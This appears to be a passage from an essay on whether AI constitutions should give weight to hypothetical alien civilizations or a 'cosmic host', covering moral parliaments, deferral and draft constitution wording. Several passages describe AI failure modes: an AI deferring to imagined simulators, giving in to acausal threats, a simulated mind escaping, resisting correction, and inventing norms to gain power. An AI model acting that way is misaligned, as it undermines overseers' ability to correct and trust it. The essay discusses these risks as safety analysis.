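People and animals on Earth certainly exist, and we know a good deal about what hurts them. Saving a life costs about $3,000, based on Tarsney's figures. Spending that money on distant civilizations instead would leave somebody without help now, for a benefit that may never reach anyone. People who build a risky technology also have special duties to those they endanger, at least on moral views where more than total welfare matters.

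*Time to think about ASI constitutions* criticises Anthropic's earlier constitution for considering mainly human welfare and essentially ignoring animals, other AI systems, and anything like the values of a cosmic host. Animals have a much stronger claim than aliens to a place in such a document, because they are already here in enormous numbers.

Those who argue for considering distant civilizations usually reply that helping them need not take anything from anyone here. A developer who has to train some character into an AI anyway loses little by making it peaceful and undemanding, and people on Earth would benefit too. Even a very small weight is enough to decide between options that are otherwise equally good. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats letting an unlikely moral theory break a tie as entirely reasonable, not fanatical.

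The reply fails when the interests of distant civilizations conflict with those of people on Earth. A company that rushed to build superintelligence because it thought the cosmic host was impatient would be risking lives on a guess. So would a government that stopped protecting people from pandemics because aliens could replace humanity. In such cases the stronger evidence supports putting people on Earth first, and anyone arguing for the distant civilizations would need much better reasons than have been offered so far.

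### Whether an AI should think about aliens at all

Some safety researchers would go further and keep early AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences. They worry that an AI powerful enough to model an alien mind in detail could create several dangers:

- The simulated mind might be hostile and find a way to escape into the real world.
- The AI might conclude that it is probably inside a simulation, and start trying to please whoever runs it.
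- It might predict that an alien superintelligence would do something terrible unless it changed its own goals, and give in to the threat.
- The simulated aliens might themselves be conscious and suffer.

No ordinary task requires a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences, so these researchers suggest designing the first powerful systems to avoid this unless their alignment and robustness are extremely secure. The danger also disappears if the AI is too weak to model such a mind.

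The AI researcher Paul Christiano is not worried about the danger of an AI simulating a hostile mind. He adds that if safety researchers promote strange-sounding dangers without solid arguments, people will stop listening when they raise real ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, replies that the danger arises when designers deliberately restrain an AI with great computing power, because a smaller mind simulated inside it might not be restrained. He agrees that this would not be high on his list of things to explain to sceptics.

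This precaution conflicts with Bostrom's hope that superintelligence will work out what the cosmic norms are, because it forbids an AI from trying to discover what alien superintelligences expect of one another. Developers could resolve part of the conflict by securing alignment first and asking about cosmic norms later. But if alignment also fixes the AI's values, the answer might come too late to affect them.

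Training an AI to cooperate avoids most of the difficulty, because the AI could learn to deal fairly with others without modelling any particular alien, much as a child can learn to be considerate without modelling every stranger she might meet. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is also less dangerous in this respect than acausal trade, because it doesn't require a model of a particular partner.

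A complete ban would also be hard to enforce. A capable AI considering why we have found no signs of alien life would naturally think about advanced civilizations, and today's language models can already discuss them at length. Such discussion is very different from simulating an alien mind in detail, so a developer might restrict only the detailed simulations.

### Leaving the question to a wiser generation

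Our ignorance is one reason to let a later generation decide. Bostrom suggests that a host might accept this, because it may care much more about what a powerful and well-informed civilization does than about what we do. A better-informed civilization should also see any selfish reasons for following cosmic norms more clearly than we do. But Bostrom warns that it may lack the motive to follow those norms if the only remaining reasons are moral ones.

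Suppose people now know so little that they have a 30 per cent chance of making the right choice about expansion. A later generation would have a 90 per cent chance of knowing the right choice, but would act on it only if willing. Deferring is better if the chance that the later generation is willing is greater than one in three (0.3 / 0.9). The case for deferring is strong on these invented numbers, but it disappears if power or comfort has made that generation indifferent to others.

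Delaying cosmic expansion would lose very little. Ord estimates that a thousand-year delay would put only about one part in five million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. People who need medical advances can't wait that long, but those advances don't require reaching other galaxies. Humanity could therefore use a safe superintelligence on Earth and still postpone launching probes.

Keeping the choice open requires action now. A single company or AI could end the delay by launching a self-copying probe, and a superintelligence with fixed values could leave later generations nothing to decide. People who want to defer the choice would have to prevent both. They would also have to pass on the willingness to consider other civilizations, perhaps by setting up institutions that must hear the case for those civilizations before anyone leaves the Solar System.

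### A small vote that could grow

A moral parliament could give cosmic norms some influence now without letting them dominate decisions. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how plausible people find it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Cosmic norms might start with a very small share of the votes and gain more as the evidence for them improved. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tried weights from zero to 90 per cent, and on present evidence a cautious developer would stay near the bottom of that range.

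How the parliament adds up its views matters as much as the share. Suppose the cosmic delegates have 5 per cent of the votes and think a plan is worth 1,000 points, perhaps because it claims a galaxy for the common pool. Everyone else rates it at −10. The weighted average is

$$0.95 \times (-10) + 0.05 \times 1000 = 40.5,$$

so the plan passes even though 95 per cent of the votes are against it.

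*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* finds that averaging is prone to this problem and that choosing by the median avoids it completely. The median here is −10 and stays there until the cosmic delegates have half the votes. A trimmed average, which drops the most extreme scores before averaging, helps somewhat. If it drops 5 per cent of the votes at each end, the plan gets −10. But if the cosmic share grows to 6 per cent, the trimmed score rises to about 1.2 and the plan passes, so a growing share could change policy suddenly.

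The median has the opposite fault, because a small minority almost never affects the result. Bargaining could give the minority some influence. The cosmic delegates might support the majority on most questions in return for a rule that no probe may land on a planet with life. The other delegates might agree, since they would give up almost nothing.

Somebody would also have to decide when the cosmic share should grow. A confirmed signal from another civilization would be a good reason to increase the votes for avoiding displacement, but it would show little about whether a host has norms. An AI's claim to have discovered such norms would be weak grounds for an increase, because a misaligned AI might claim whatever norms gave it more power. A sensible parliament would require evidence that humans could check and would limit how fast the share could rise.

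### What a developer might write

Suppose a company is drafting the guiding document for its next AI model, which will do research and help train later models. As Lawfare explains, such a document is meant to shape a model's character rather than govern each answer. The company has no evidence of any alien civilization, but it accepts that an AI descended from this model might one day meet one.

Telling the model to follow the norms of the cosmic host would be a mistake, though it is the most direct option. The company can't say what those norms are, the model couldn't check its guesses about them, and anyone who wanted to misuse the model could pretend to speak for the host.

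The instruction could also undermine human control. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells the model to put broad safety ahead of its other ethical principles for now, which means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, even if it is confident in its reasoning. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it. A model that believed in a higher authority than its overseers might resist correction when it was wrong.

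The effect would also be hard to predict. In the 2026 test of language models reported in *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, Gemini 3 Pro ranked the cosmic host's answer last in 53 per cent of cases and first in 35 per cent, even with a constitution that put the chance of a host at 90 per cent. A company that wrote such a constitution could not be confident that its model would agree with it.

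A milder option is to ask the model to work out what distant civilizations would want and give those wishes some weight. This could encourage the kind of modelling that some safety researchers want to prevent. It might also teach the model something its developer did not intend, since Anthropic warns that training even a narrow behaviour can change a model's broader understanding of itself. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A model trained to regularly consider the wishes of hypothetical civilizations might similarly learn that it doesn't really answer to people.

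The company could instead describe the character it wants without mentioning a host. It might write that the model should treat other minds fairly whatever their origin, avoid threats and needless conflict, take no more resources than its task requires, and leave irreversible decisions to people. These traits would all be useful even if humanity were alone, and they would satisfy most of what the four proposals have in common.

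Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it favours rules where mistakes would be very serious or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Both reasons support firm rules on some points here. The company could forbid the model to obey any message that claims the authority of aliens, simulators or gods, or to help launch self-copying probes without public authorisation. It could also forbid permanent commitments to distant agents.

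The document could also reasonably leave out these stakeholders if the rest of it already encouraged fairness and caution. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's hope that its model, like people, can be ethical without first settling difficult philosophical questions. But the document would then lack the rules on false authorities and probes, which a general commitment to decency might not cover.

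A company that held a moral parliament would probably reach much the same text. The delegates for people on Earth would want human oversight and protection from fraud, and the few cosmic delegates would ask for restraint about resources and a promise to revisit the question. Anthropic already expects to revise its document as its understanding improves. It could name events that would prompt a review, such as the discovery of another civilization or the first plan to give an AI control of machines that can copy themselves beyond Earth.
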